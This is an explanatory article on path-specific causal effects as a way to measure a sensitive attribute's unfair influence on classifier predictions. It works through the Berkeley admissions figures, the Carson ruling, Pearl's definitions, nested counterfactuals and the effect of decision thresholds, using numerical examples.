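# Path-specific causal effects as a measure of unfair influence on a classifier's predictions

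## Why split a sensitive attribute's influence by pathway?

In causal inference, a path-specific causal effect measures how much changing one variable would alter another through selected chains of cause and effect, while the remaining chains stay as they were. Researchers on algorithmic fairness use it to estimate how much a sensitive attribute A, such as sex or race, influences a decision through chains they judge discriminatory, separately from its influence through chains they judge acceptable.

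In this research, the decision usually comes from a classifier, a program that assigns cases to categories. A bank's classifier might use an applicant's income, debts and postcode, called input features, to predict whether the applicant will repay a loan. The prediction is written Ŷ. Developers train the classifier on past cases with recorded outcomes, called labels and written Y. In the bank's case, the label is whether an earlier borrower repaid. Sometimes the label is itself a human decision. A classifier trained on a university's past admissions uses the committee's decisions as labels, so its predictions will tend to reflect whatever influenced those decisions, including prejudice.

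### The Berkeley admissions figures

The usual teaching example is graduate admission at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. The R Documentation page *Student Admissions at UC Berkeley* covers 4,526 applicants to the six largest departments. These departments admitted 1,198 of 2,691 men (44.5%) and 557 of 1,835 women (30.4%), a gap of 14 percentage points. The figures look quite different when they are broken down by department.

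| Department | Women admitted | Men admitted | Women applying | Men applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 62% | 108 | 825 |
| B | 68% | 63% | 25 | 560 |
| C | 34% | 37% | 593 | 325 |
| D | 35% | 33% | 375 | 417 |
| E | 24% | 28% | 393 | 191 |
| F | 7% | 6% | 341 | 373 |

Women had the higher admission rate in four of the six departments, and the largest difference, 20 points in department A, was in their favour. The overall gap arose because men and women applied to different departments. Just over half of the men, but only 7% of the women, applied to departments A and B, which admitted more than 60% of their applicants.

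Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, removed this difference by weighting each department's admission rate by its total number of applicants, using the same weights for both sexes. The weighted rates were 39% for men and 43% for women. So the raw figures suggest a bias against women, and the reweighted ones suggest, if anything, a slight bias against men. Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things, and a causal model makes it possible to state what each one measures.

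### Causal graphs, interventions and counterfactuals

A causal graph is a diagram with arrows from each variable to the variables it directly causes, and the arrows never form a loop. In the Berkeley case, arrows run from sex to department choice, from department choice to the admission decision, and from sex directly to the decision. Department choice is therefore a mediator, a variable that sex affects and that in turn affects the outcome. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) points out that an arrow only allows for an influence, which may be zero. Omitting an arrow is a stronger assumption because it rules out any direct influence.

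A confounder is a common cause of two variables, and it makes them vary together even if neither affects the other. An applicant's state of residence would confound department choice and admission if it influenced both which department they applied to and how committees treated them.

Behind each arrow stands a structural equation, a function that computes a variable from its direct causes and a noise term, which represents everything the model leaves out. Plečko and Bareinboim wrote a simplified Berkeley in this form, with the departments merged into two groups:

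D = 1 if U_D < 0.5 + 0.2·A, and 0 otherwise

Y = 1 if U_Y < 0.1 + 0·A + 0.7·D, and 0 otherwise

Here A is 1 for men and 0 for women, D is 1 for the sciences and 0 for arts and humanities, and Y is 1 for admission. The noise terms U_D and U_Y are independent random numbers between 0 and 1 that represent, respectively, the applicant's inclination towards science and the impression left at interview. Lower numbers mean a stronger inclination and a better impression. Half of the women and 70% of the men choose the sciences, which admit 80% of applicants of either sex, while arts and humanities admit 10%. The overall admission rates are therefore 59% for men and 45% for women. The 14-point gap matches Berkeley's, though the rates themselves differ, and it arises even though the coefficient on sex in the admission equation is zero.

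An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged. For example, if the university assigned every applicant to the sciences, D would be 1 for everyone regardless of sex, and the admission rate would be 80%.

A counterfactual concerns one particular person. The analyst keeps that person's noise terms, changes one variable and recomputes the variables that depend on it. For example, a woman with U_D = 0.6 and U_Y = 0.5 has a threshold of 0.5 for choosing the sciences, so she applies to arts and humanities, where the admission threshold is 0.1, and the committee rejects her. If she had been a man, her threshold for the sciences would have been 0.7. She would have applied there, where the admission threshold would have been 0.8, and the committee would have admitted her. If the analyst changes her sex only on the arrow that leads directly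 to the committee's decision, and leaves her department as it was, the committee still rejects her. Her sex therefore affected her result entirely through her choice of department.

### The gap, the total effect and the effect along a pathway

The observed gap is the difference between two groups' rates in the data. The total causal effect is the average change in the outcome, through all pathways, if an intervention switched the attribute from one value to the other for everyone. A path-specific effect (formally defined in the next section) includes only the change that occurs through the chosen pathways.

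In Plečko and Bareinboim's model, the gap equals the total effect, 14 points, because nothing confounds sex and admission. All of that effect runs through department choice. Suppose instead that half of each sex chose the sciences and that committees raised men's probability of admission by 14 percentage points. The overall rates would still be 59% and 45%, and the total effect would still be 14 points, but all of it would come from committees favouring men. An auditor who knew only the overall rates and the total effect could not tell the two universities apart.

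With a confounder present, the gap in rates between groups can also misstate the total effect. Nabi and Shpitser (2018), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, constructed a hiring example in which the sensitive attribute is a criminal conviction, 99% of men and 1% of women have one, and employers prefer men. Employers hire 5.95% of people with convictions and 5.15% of those without, a small difference in favour of people with convictions. Yet if convictions were assigned at random, the same employers would hire 3.5% of people with one and 12.5% of people without. The observed rates hide this strong penalty because sex affects both conviction and hiring. The numbers are deliberately extreme, but the same masking can occur whenever a common cause pushes the gap in the opposite direction to the effect.

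A gap between groups in real data can have several sources. Plečko and Bareinboim cite the risk scores that courts in Broward County, Florida, used to predict reoffending. Non-white people were nine percentage points more likely than white people to be classified as high risk. Part of such a gap may reflect age differences between the groups, part may arise through prior offence counts, and part may come directly from race.

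The total effect can also be small even when individual pathways are harmful. In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, first published in 2001, Pearl (2013) describes a contraceptive pill that doctors suspected of causing blood clots. The pill may raise the risk of clots directly but lower it by preventing pregnancy, which also promotes clots. Someone who looked only at the total effect could miss the direct hazard. Similarly, they could miss that an employer marks women down directly if another pathway raises women's chances.

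### Why leaving the attribute out is not enough

A developer worried about discrimination might withhold the attribute from the classifier, a practice known as fairness through unawareness. In the graph, this deletes the arrow from the attribute to the prediction but leaves every indirect path in place. A classifier trained on the simplified Berkeley data with only the applicant's department as input will predict an admission probability of 80% for the sciences and 10% for arts and humanities. Its predictions average 59% for men and 45% for women, the same gap as in the data, even though it never received anyone's sex.

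That classifier only passes on the effect of department choice, and whether this is a fair pathway is a separate judgement. Omitting sex from the inputs fails more plainly where the committees behind the labels did mark women down. Training gives weight to any feature that helps predict the label, so if sex helped determine the label, features that reveal sex will be useful too. *Fairness-Aware Machine Learning* gives the example of occupation, which differs greatly between men and women in many societies. Other features can reveal sensitive attributes in the same way. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) lists ZIP codes and surnames, and *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) adds names on a résumé and browsing histories. Barocas and Selbst call such cases "redundant encodings", which *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and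 algorithmic decision-making* (2025) illustrates with a bank whose records omit skin colour but include a postcode that correlates with racial origin. Even *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity* (2025), which re-examines the practice, starts from the finding that omission is generally insufficient.

Looking for proxies one at a time is not enough, because several features that each reveal a little about the sensitive attribute may together reveal it accurately. Ceccon and colleagues therefore train a second classifier to predict the attribute from all the other features, and use how well it predicts as a measure of the proxies' strength. Sharma worries that an overall score like this can miss a feature that identifies only a few people. For example, a yes-or-no feature might be "no" for every man and "yes" for a handful of women. It would be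 a weak predictor of sex overall, but it would identify those few women with certainty, and a flexible model could treat them differently.

Both tests measure how much information about the attribute the features contain, but not how it got there, which matters when deciding what to remove. In Sharma's example, length of credit history may be a proxy for age and also a good predictor of whether a person repays. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, object that developers who discard the attribute, or remove every trace of it from the data, treat its whole influence as unfair. In the simplified Berkeley example, removing every trace of sex would mean dropping department as well, since the two are correlated. The classifier would then have no inputs left and would give every applicant the same 52%.

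### *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*

Pearl, and later Nabi and Shpitser, found a legal basis for separating the pathways in *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel Corporation*, which the United States Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit decided on 22 April 1996. According to the opinion, published on FindLaw, the company dismissed Cathy Carson before her probation ended. Carson alleged that she was fired because of her race and that a black co-worker should have been dismissed instead, although she, the supervisor who fired her and her replacement were all white. The company said she was a mediocre employee who could not get along with colleagues. She lost because the judges saw no evidence that would justify a trial on whether race was the real reason.

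They rejected the idea that the replacement's race could settle such a case. They wrote that the central question is whether the employer would have acted in the same way had the employee been of another race, sex, age or religion and "everything else had remained the same". They imagined an employer who keeps black workers only if they rank in the top quarter of the staff, but keeps white workers who rank in the top half. A black employee at the 60th percentile loses a job that a white colleague with the same ranking keeps, and the employer has still discriminated even if it hires a black successor.

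Pearl's interpretation depends on the clause about everything else. A person's sex may affect their qualifications, and qualifications affect hiring. If the imagined change of sex could also change the qualifications, the court would be asking about the total effect. Because the clause holds qualifications fixed, only the direct arrow from sex to the decision remains. Pearl's formal version changes the applicant's sex but keeps every other characteristic at the value it would have had under the original sex, which is the reference value. If the decision changes, sex had a direct effect. Nabi and Shpitser divide the court's sentence in the same way. For a female applicant, the part about a different sex means setting sex to male where it enters the hiring decision, and the part about everything else means keeping her job characteristics as they are for her as a woman. Sex thus takes two values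 at once, on different arrows, which no ordinary intervention on sex could produce.

Experiments can come close to isolating the direct pathway. In the résumé studies that Nabi and Shpitser mention, researchers sent employers identical applications under white-sounding and African-American-sounding names. Because the qualifications stayed fixed while the apparent race changed, a difference in responses suggested that race affected them directly.

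The judges called their question the central one in "any" employment-discrimination case, but under American law it is not central to all of them. The question fits disparate treatment, where an employer treats someone differently because of a protected characteristic. The law also recognises disparate impact, where a rule that is neutral on its face harms one group more than another. That harm may run through a mediator such as a test or a required qualification. Nabi and Shpitser therefore kept the form of Pearl's counterfactual but dropped the restriction to the direct arrow. They treat discrimination as an effect of the sensitive attribute along pathways that are impermissible in the case at hand. For example, the pathway through a fitness test that favours men may be permissible in hiring for construction but not for accounting.

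## How is a path-specific effect defined?

The simplest way to isolate an attribute's direct effect is to hold the mediators at chosen values and change only the attribute. Consider an invented employer who looks at whether applicants have a degree. Let A be the applicant's sex, M the degree and Y the decision to hire. The reference value a' is male and the new value a is female. The noise terms are independent, and the structural equations produce these rates:

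| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Have a degree | 60% | 50% |
| Hired if they have a degree | 80% | 40% |
| Hired if they have no degree | 20% | 20% |

Overall, the employer hires 56% of men and 30% of women, so the total effect of changing sex from male to female is −26 percentage points. Some of this effect arises because the employer treats women with degrees more harshly than men with degrees, and some because a smaller share of women have degrees.

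### Controlled effects

Write Y(a, m) for the decision an applicant would receive if an intervention set their sex to a and their degree status to m. The controlled direct effect is

E[Y(a, m)] − E[Y(a', m)],

where E is the average over all applicants and m is the same for everyone. If everyone had a degree, the effect would be −40 points. If nobody had one, it would be zero. The analyst has to choose m, and Pearl calls this approach prescriptive because it suits decisions about what level of the mediator to impose. He imagines a drug that gives patients headaches, for which they take aspirin, which may in turn change how well the drug works. A doctor deciding whether to encourage aspirin needs to know the drug's effect both with and without it.

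There is no controlled indirect effect. Holding the degree fixed blocks the pathway through it and leaves the direct arrow open. Isolating the indirect effect would require blocking the direct arrow instead, but no variable lies on that arrow to hold fixed.

Subtracting the controlled direct effect from the total effect gives the indirect effect in linear models without interactions, because the direct effect is then the same at every value of the mediator. In other models, the result can depend on the value at which the analyst fixes the mediator. In the hiring example, subtraction gives an indirect effect of −26 points if the analyst sets everyone to have no degree, and +14 points if the analyst sets everyone to have one. The difference in degrees would seem to harm women in the first calculation and help them in the second.

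### Natural effects

Natural effects avoid this choice by giving each person the mediator value they would have had under one value of the attribute. This requires a nested counterfactual, in which one counterfactual is an input to another. In Y(a, M(a')), M(a') is the degree status the applicant would have had as a man. The whole expression is the decision the applicant would receive if they had that degree status but the employer treated them as a woman.

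The natural direct effect compares this decision with the one at the reference value:

E[Y(a, M(a'))] − E[Y(a')].

Pearl interprets the natural direct effect as the change in men's hiring rate if employers had to treat men's applications as though they came from women. In the example, 60% of men have degrees. If the employer applied its hiring rates for women, it would hire 40% of those men and 20% of the others, or 32% of men overall. Men's actual hiring rate is 56%, so the natural direct effect is 32 − 56 = −24 percentage points. This equals the average of the two controlled direct effects, −40 and 0, weighted by the shares of men with and without degrees.

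For the natural indirect effect, Pearl keeps the direct arrow at the reference value and changes the mediator:

E[Y(a', M(a))] − E[Y(a')].

The natural indirect effect is the change in men's hiring rate if men had the same qualifications as women but the employer still treated them as men. Half of the men would have degrees, and the employer would hire 50% of the men overall, so the effect is −6 points. Pearl suggests using this effect to predict the difference in hiring that would remain if a law stopped employers from asking about sex and nothing else in the application revealed it. That difference would have to come through qualifications, and its size can be predicted from data collected before the law. In the example, the prediction of −6 points assumes that the employer would then treat everyone as it now treats men.

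Controlled and natural direct effects can differ even for a single person. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when on the drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero for this patient because it holds aspirin at the level they would take without the drug, which is none. The controlled direct effect is not zero if the analyst sets aspirin to a level at which the drug works.

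These ideas came from epidemiology. Richardson and Rotnitzky report in *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2014) that epidemiologists had discussed the direct and indirect effects of time-varying exposures only informally until Robins published a formal model in 1986. Steen and Vansteelandt, in *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018), credit Robins and Greenland with introducing nested counterfactuals in 1992 to separate direct and indirect effects. Robins and Greenland defined "pure" and "total" versions of these effects. Pearl renamed the pure direct effect "natural" because the mediator takes the value it would naturally have had for each person.

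The newer term "natural indirect effect" has two definitions. Steen and Vansteelandt define it as E[Y(a)] − E[Y(a, M(a'))], which Robins and Greenland called the total indirect effect. Pearl's definition matches what Robins and Greenland called the pure indirect effect. In the hiring example, Steen and Vansteelandt's formula gives 30 − 32 = −2 points, whereas Pearl's gives −6. Because pathways can interact, only the −2 sums with the direct effect of −24 to the total effect of −26. A published "natural indirect effect" is therefore hard to interpret without its formula.

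### Pearl's general definition

Direct and indirect effects divide the pathways into only two groups, the direct arrow and everything else. An analyst who objects to one indirect pathway but accepts another needs a finer division. Pearl's 2001 definition covers any selection of pathways that can be specified by a set of arrows. In his notation, the variable X changes from a reference value x* to a new value x. The procedure has four steps.

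1. Choose a subgraph g, made up of the arrows on the pathways of interest.
2. For each variable, divide its parents (its direct causes) into those whose arrow to the variable belongs to g and those whose arrow does not.
3. Rewrite the variable's equation. Parents linked through g enter with whatever values they take in the new model. The other parents enter as constants, equal to the values they would have had for the same person under x*.
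4. Change X from x* to x in this modified model. The resulting change in Y is the path-specific effect.

Pearl writes the third step as

f*(pa, u; g) = f(pa(g), pa*(ḡ), u).

Here f is the original equation, u is the person's noise, pa(g) are the parents linked through g, and pa*(ḡ) are the reference values of the other parents.

His illustration is a graph in which X affects Z and W, Z affects W and Y, and W affects Y. He leaves the equations general. For a simple case, let z = x, w = z + x and y = z + 2w + zw, with no noise, and let X change from 0 to 1. At the reference value x = 0, all the variables are 0. If the change travels along every pathway, z becomes 1, w becomes 2 and y becomes 1 + 4 + 2 = 7, so the total effect is 7.

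For the effect along X→Z→W→Y alone, g contains the arrows X→Z, Z→W and W→Y. The arrows X→W and Z→Y are not in g, so the equation for W uses the constant 0 in place of X, and the equation for Y uses the constant 0 in place of Z.

| Variable | Original equation | Modified equation | Value when x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z | z = x | z = x | 1 |
| W | w = z + x | w = z + 0 | 1 |
| Y | y = z + 2w + zw | y = 0 + 2w + 0·w | 2 |

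The path-specific effect is 2. The calculation uses Z's new value, 1, to compute W and Z's old value, 0, to compute Y.

An analyst could not obtain this effect by holding variables fixed, because fixing either Z or W blocks the pathway X→Z→W→Y. Fixing Z at 0 and changing X would still raise y by 2, but that change would travel along X→W→Y, a different pathway that happens to have the same effect with these numbers.

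Pearl therefore describes his method as switching paths instead of fixing variables. It keeps the equation that an ordinary intervention would replace, and changes which inputs reach it. He argues that some practical questions have this form. Suppose the maker of the drug that causes headaches wants to know whether the drug would still work without that side effect. Setting every patient's headaches to zero would be the wrong model, because patients also get headaches for other reasons. The manufacturer is only removing the drug's influence on headaches, which means disabling the arrow from the drug to headaches.

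The definition also works for equations of any form. *Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding* (Shpitser, 2012) contrasts this generality with the usual practice in psychology of fitting linear regressions and multiplying the coefficients along a pathway. That product equals the path-specific effect if the equations are linear and contain no interactions, but it may not if there are interactions or the outcome is yes-or-no, such as a hiring decision.

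### Writing the effect as a nested counterfactual

Instead of rewriting equations, an analyst can write the outcome as a single nested counterfactual. Shpitser gives a rule for doing so. He colours the arrows on the chosen pathways green and the others blue, then works backwards from Y. For each direct cause of Y:

- **If the arrow is blue**, use the cause's value under a'. If the cause is A itself, use a'.
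- **If the arrow is green**, use a when the cause is A. For any other cause, apply the same rule to that variable as though it were the outcome.

The process stops when every branch has reached a value of A. In symbols, let V_g be the value of a variable V when only the green pathways respond to the change. Then

V_g = V({W_g : W→V is green}, {W(a') : W→V is blue}),

where W runs over the direct causes of V, and A counts as a on green arrows and a' on blue ones.

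Steen and Vansteelandt's example, a trial of a job training programme, has two mediators. The trial's researchers invited 1,249 unemployed people to workshops and gave another 552 a booklet of job search tips. Let A be the type of help, with a the workshop and the reference value a' the booklet. Let L be the person's confidence in their abilities, M whether they found work, and Y their depressive symptoms. A affects L, M and Y, L affects M and Y, and M affects Y.

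Suppose the question is how much the workshops reduced depression by helping people find work in ways other than raising their confidence. The only green pathway is then A→M→Y. Y has three direct causes. The arrows from A and L are blue, so they supply a' and L(a'). The arrow from M is green, so the rule moves back to M, which has two direct causes. The arrow from A to M is green and supplies a, while the arrow from L to M is blue and supplies L(a'). The result is

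Y(a', L(a'), M(a, L(a'))).

This represents the symptoms a person would have if they had received the booklet and had the resulting confidence, but had the employment status that the workshop would have produced at that level of confidence. The path-specific effect is the average of this quantity minus E[Y(a')]. Nabi and Shpitser, and Chiappa and Gillam, use the same expression in their work on fairness, with the sensitive attribute in place of the workshop.

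A different choice of pathway requires one variable to take two values. For A→L→Y alone, the rule gives Y(a', L(a), M(a', L(a'))). Confidence (L) takes its workshop value where it enters Y directly and its booklet value where it enters M, just as Z took two values in Pearl's example. The expression is still well defined, but data generally cannot determine such an effect without further assumptions.

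In *Inference for Causal Path-Specific Effects in Longitudinal Studies with Repeated Treatments*, Ou, He and Nabi (2026) handle these cases by labelling each version of a variable with the route it takes to the outcome. All versions share the same noise term, so they describe the same person.

Their labels can also distinguish selections of pathways that coloured arrows cannot. Suppose sex affects field of study and working hours, both of these affect salary, and salary affects a loan decision directly and through savings. An analyst might select the pathway from sex to the decision through field of study, salary and savings, and the pathway through hours and salary that bypasses savings. Every arrow in the graph lies on one of these two pathways, so Shpitser's colouring would turn them all green and include two pathways that the analyst did not choose. Under Ou and colleagues' rule, the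 salary value used to determine savings responds only to the change in field of study, while the value that directly affects the decision responds only to the change in hours.

### What Avin, Shpitser and Pearl added

Pearl defines a path-specific effect by changing the model's equations, whereas a nested counterfactual refers to the original model. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) proved in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* that every effect under Pearl's definition has an equivalent counterfactual formula in the original model, so analysts can use whichever form is more convenient. The paper is best known for showing which of these effects can be determined from experiments.

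It also contains two rules for changing which arrows are blocked (those outside g) without changing the effect. If every arrow leaving a variable is blocked, the analyst can block the arrows entering it instead. The analyst can also unblock an arrow if every pathway through it is already blocked upstream.

Avin and colleagues apply their method to AZT, a drug for AIDS patients that can cause pneumonia and severe headaches. Patients take antibiotics for the pneumonia and painkillers for the headaches, and both medicines may affect survival. To find AZT's effect on survival if painkiller use stayed as it would have been without AZT, a researcher could block the arrow from painkillers to survival. Because headaches affect only painkiller use in this graph, and painkillers affect only survival, the first rule moves the block back to the arrow from AZT to headaches without changing the answer.

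We cannot move the block for antibiotics back to the arrow from AZT to pneumonia, because pneumonia also affects survival directly. Blocking that arrow would remove this direct harm too, so we would be measuring a different effect.

### An information-based alternative

Gong and Zhu (2021), in *Path-specific Effects Based on Information Accounts of Causality*, propose a different definition based on a philosophical view of causation as the transfer of information. They send a new value of the attribute along one pathway and keep every other input at its actual value. They also draw new noise terms for the variables on the pathway, whereas a nested counterfactual keeps the person's original ones.

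The first difference matters when people have different actual values of the attribute. In the numerical version of Pearl's example, his method compares everyone with the reference value 0, and the modified model gives y = 2 for each person. Gong and Zhu's method keeps the inputs off the pathway at each person's actual values. If it sends the value 1 along X→Z→W→Y, a person whose actual X is 0 also gets y = 2, but a person whose actual X is 1 stays at y = 7.

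The new noise terms affect what the definition can establish about an individual. In the simplified Berkeley example, a nested counterfactual along the pathway through department choice keeps the rejected woman's two noise terms, so it determines that she would have been admitted. Gong and Zhu's method redraws both and gives her a 59% chance of admission, the same as any other woman in the model.

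Averaged over all women, both definitions give 59% in this example. They can give different averages when one variable must take two values at once, as Z does in Pearl's graph. Even then, Gong and Zhu can compute their quantity from data if the causal graph is right and the noise terms are independent. But their quantity does not answer the question in *Carson*, which concerned one and the same employee.

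## How does the effect apply to a prediction?

Researchers record the outcomes discussed so far, such as an admission or a patient's depressive symptoms, and try to work out the structural equations that produced them. A classifier's prediction Ŷ is different because a program computes it from a list of inputs. The graph of Berkeley's admissions includes the committee's decision Y, but not the output of a classifier later trained on those decisions.

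Y and Ŷ need separate places in the causal graph even if the classifier is perfectly accurate. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a bank, where Y is whether a client defaults and Ŷ determines whether the bank lends. If prejudiced employers turn away members of one group, more of that group will be unemployed and more will default. The sensitive attribute then affects Y, and a bank that predicted Y perfectly would pass the whole effect on to its lending. The bank can choose a different formula for Ŷ, even though it cannot change how the employers behave.

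### The classifier as a structural equation

Chikahara, Sakaue and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Individually Fair Classifier with Path-Specific Causal-Effect Constraint*, include the prediction Ŷ in the causal model. They draw an arrow to Ŷ from each of the classifier's inputs and use the trained classifier h as the structural equation for Ŷ. The definitions from the previous section then apply to Ŷ as they do to any other variable.

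One of their examples concerns hiring for a physically demanding job. In a simplified version with invented numbers, A is the applicant's sex (0 for a woman, 1 for a man), Q is qualifications, D is years of career break and M is physical strength:

D = 2 − 2A + U_D

M = 3 + 2A + U_M

S = A + Q − D + M

Ŷ = 1 (hire) if S is 6 or more, and 0 otherwise

With the same noise terms, a woman takes two more years of career break than a man, and her strength is two points lower. Sex does not affect qualifications. The classifier computes the score S, which includes an extra point for men, and turns it into a decision.

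The equations for D and M describe the world, so the analyst has to estimate or assume them. The equations for S and Ŷ describe a program, which anyone with access can run on any input. Hidden causes can affect the prediction only through an input. If the employer retrains the classifier, the equations for S and Ŷ change while those for D and M stay the same, so two classifiers can have different unfair effects on the same applicants.

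When a classifier also uses random numbers, Chikahara and colleagues add a noise term, Ŷ = h(A, Q, D, M, U_Y), and keep its value fixed when they change the attribute. Suppose a classifier hires borderline applicants with a probability of 50%, whatever their sex. If the analyst keeps the same random number when changing an applicant's sex, the decision stays the same. If the analyst drew a new one, the two decisions would differ half the time, which would look like an effect of sex.

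The prediction Ŷ has no outgoing arrows in this model, so the effect stops there. In practice, a refused loan may lower someone's later income and so change the data that future classifiers learn from. *Causal Interventions for Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2018) also describes adding the predictor to the graph, and points out that modelling such consequences would require data collected over time or many assumptions about society.

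### Calculating the effect for one applicant

The unfair pathways, written π, are the directed paths from the attribute to the prediction that the analyst judges impermissible. Suppose that these are the direct arrow A→Ŷ and the pathway through career breaks, A→D→Ŷ. The analyst accepts the pathway through strength because the job requires it. With female as the reference value, the unfair effect for one person is

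h(1, Q, D(1), M(0)) − h(0, Q, D(0), M(0)).

D(1) is the career break the person would have taken as a man, and M(0) is the strength they would have as a woman.

For example, a woman with Q = 2, D = 2 and M = 3 has a score of 0 + 2 − 2 + 3 = 3, so the employer rejects her. Calculating the effect for her takes three steps, which Kusner and colleagues call abduction, action and prediction.

1. **Recover the noise.** Her career break satisfies 2 = 2 − 0 + U_D, so U_D = 0. Her strength satisfies 3 = 3 + 0 + U_M, so U_M = 0.
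2. **Change the attribute along π.** A becomes 1 in the equations for D and S but stays 0 in the equation for M. Her career break becomes 2 − 2 + 0 = 0 years, and her strength remains 3.
3. **Recompute the prediction.** Her score is now 1 + 2 − 0 + 3 = 6, and the employer hires her.

The decision changes from 0 to 1, so the unfair effect is 1.

For a man, neither prediction in the formula has to be the one he actually received. For example, the employer hires a man with Q = 2, D = 1 and M = 4, whose score is 6. His noise terms are U_D = 1 and U_M = −1. As a woman, he would have had a three-year break, a strength of 2 and a score of 1. Changing sex to male along π raises that score to 4, which is still a rejection, so his unfair effect is 0.

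Chikahara and colleagues note that the analyst can also use male as the reference value. The comparison then starts from this man's actual score of 6. Changing his sex to female along π gives 0 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 3, so he loses the job and the effect is −1. Analysts who report effects for individuals therefore need to state the reference value.

The analyst could recover the noise exactly in these examples because each value of D and M corresponds to only one value of the noise. This is not always possible. In the simplified Berkeley model, if a woman chose arts and humanities, the analyst knows only that her U_D was between 0.5 and 1. She would have chosen the sciences as a man if her U_D was below 0.7, which has a probability of 0.4. The classifier trained on department alone predicts a 10% chance of admission for her. If she had been a man, the prediction would have been 80% with probability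 0.4 and 10% with probability 0.6, or 38% on average.

### Changing only the recorded attribute

A simpler test is to run the classifier twice, changing only the sex recorded in the input. It requires only access to the classifier, not a causal model. The table compares this test with the calculation along π for the same woman.

| | Recorded details | Sex changed along π | Only recorded sex changed |
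|---|---|---|---|
| Sex (A) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Qualifications (Q) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Career break (D) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Strength (M) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Score (S) | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Decision | Reject | Hire | Reject |

The simpler test measures only the effect along the direct arrow. It compares her with a man who also took a two-year break, although in this model she would have taken no break if she had been a man. Under this test, her score rises by one point and the decision stays the same, so an auditor who relied on it would conclude that her sex made no difference to the result.

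If the classifier does not use sex as an input, the simpler test always gives zero, even when sex affects the score through other inputs. Suppose the employer deletes A from the formula for S. The woman still scores 3, and changing her sex along π still raises her score, this time to 5, because it removes her career break.

### Which pathways reach the prediction

Every pathway from the attribute to Ŷ passes through one of the classifier's inputs. If the attribute is not an input and affects none of the inputs, it has no effect on the prediction. Kusner and colleagues proved this in 2017, and *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) lists meeting this condition as one way to make a predictor fair. In the hiring example, a classifier that used only qualifications would meet it.

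The direct arrow from the attribute to the prediction exists only if the attribute is an input, so leaving it out is enough only when no other pathway is unfair. Kusner and colleagues tested this using a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. They trained one model to predict first-year grades from entrance exam scores, earlier grades, race and sex, and another without race and sex. They also fitted a causal model in which race, sex and an unobserved variable, knowledge, affect all the grades and scores. With it, they generated data for students with their original race or sex and with a different one, then compared the predictions. Changing a student's race altered the predictions of both models, though less for the model without race and sex, where the effect came only through exam scores and earlier grades. Changing sex made little difference because the fitted links from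 sex to these inputs were weak. These results measure the effect through all pathways together and depend on the assumed causal model being right.

Leaving the attribute out can also create an effect. In another of Kusner and colleagues' examples, an insurer predicts drivers' accident rates. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. In a simple version, let A be 1 for members of this group and let U be aggressiveness. The preference for red cars is X = A + U and the accident rate is Y = U, where A and U are independent and have equal variances.

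A linear model that uses only X predicts X/2 plus a constant, so group membership raises a person's predicted accident rate by half a point. A linear model that uses both X and A predicts X − A, which equals U, so group membership has no total effect on the prediction. An effect of +1 through car preference and a direct effect of −1 cancel out. An analyst who classed only the direct effect as unfair would find an unfair effect in this model, even though the direct effect corrects for a misleading input and race has no influence on accidents.

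### Scores and yes-or-no decisions

The analyst also has to decide whether Ŷ is the score or the final decision. For the woman in the hiring example, the unfair effect is 3 points on the score and 1 on the decision. For a single person, the effect on a yes-or-no decision can only be −1, 0 or 1. Her extra point from the direct arrow did not change the decision because it only raised her score from 3 to 4. For a woman with a score of 5, the same point would have gotten her the job.

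A small effect on scores can become a very large effect on decisions. *Mind the Gap* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2024) describes a company that had hired 49% of female applicants and 51% of male applicants. A model that knows only an applicant's sex gives women a score of 0.49 and men a score of 0.51. If the company hires everyone who scores at least 0.5, it hires every man and no women, so a 2-point gap in scores becomes a 100-point gap in hiring rates, measured in percentage points.

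Thresholds can also move an effect between pathways, as in this variation on another of their examples. Half of women and 70% of men have a PhD. The model gives women a score of 0.1 without a PhD and 0.6 with one, and gives men 0.1 more in each case. The table shows the effect of changing sex from female to male. The indirect effect is the change due to men's higher share of PhDs when the employer treats everyone as a man.

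| | Direct effect | Effect through PhD | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 10 points | 10 points | 20 points |
| Decision, threshold 0.5 | 0 | 20 points | 20 points |
| Decision, threshold 0.65 | 50 points | 20 points | 70 points |

At a threshold of 0.5, the company hires everyone with a PhD and nobody else. It could correctly report that sex has no direct effect on its decisions, even though its model gives women lower scores than equally qualified men. If it raised the threshold to 0.65 without changing the model, only men with a PhD would pass, and the direct effect would be 50 points.

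The company could avoid this distortion by hiring each applicant at random, with a probability equal to their score. The average effects on decisions would then match the average effects on scores, but applicants with identical scores could get different decisions. Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022), in *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*, add that some tasks need no threshold because the output is itself a quantity, such as the amount an insurer pays out.

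### Comparing the effects on labels and predictions

An effect on predictions may reproduce an effect already present in the labels. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that this happens along each pathway for the score that predicts the label with the smallest average squared error. Their proof assumes that the score uses the sensitive attribute, the mediators and the confounders, and that there is no unmeasured confounding. When there is no unmeasured confounding but the effects on Ŷ and Y differ, possible reasons include missing inputs, imperfect training and thresholds.

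In the Broward County data, the direct effect of race on the company's risk score was statistically distinguishable from zero, but its direct effect on actual reoffending was not. The indirect effect was smaller on the score than on reoffending. The direct effect should be treated with some caution because it includes any pathway that the graph leaves out. If race affected the score through an input that the researchers had no record of, that influence would appear as a direct effect.

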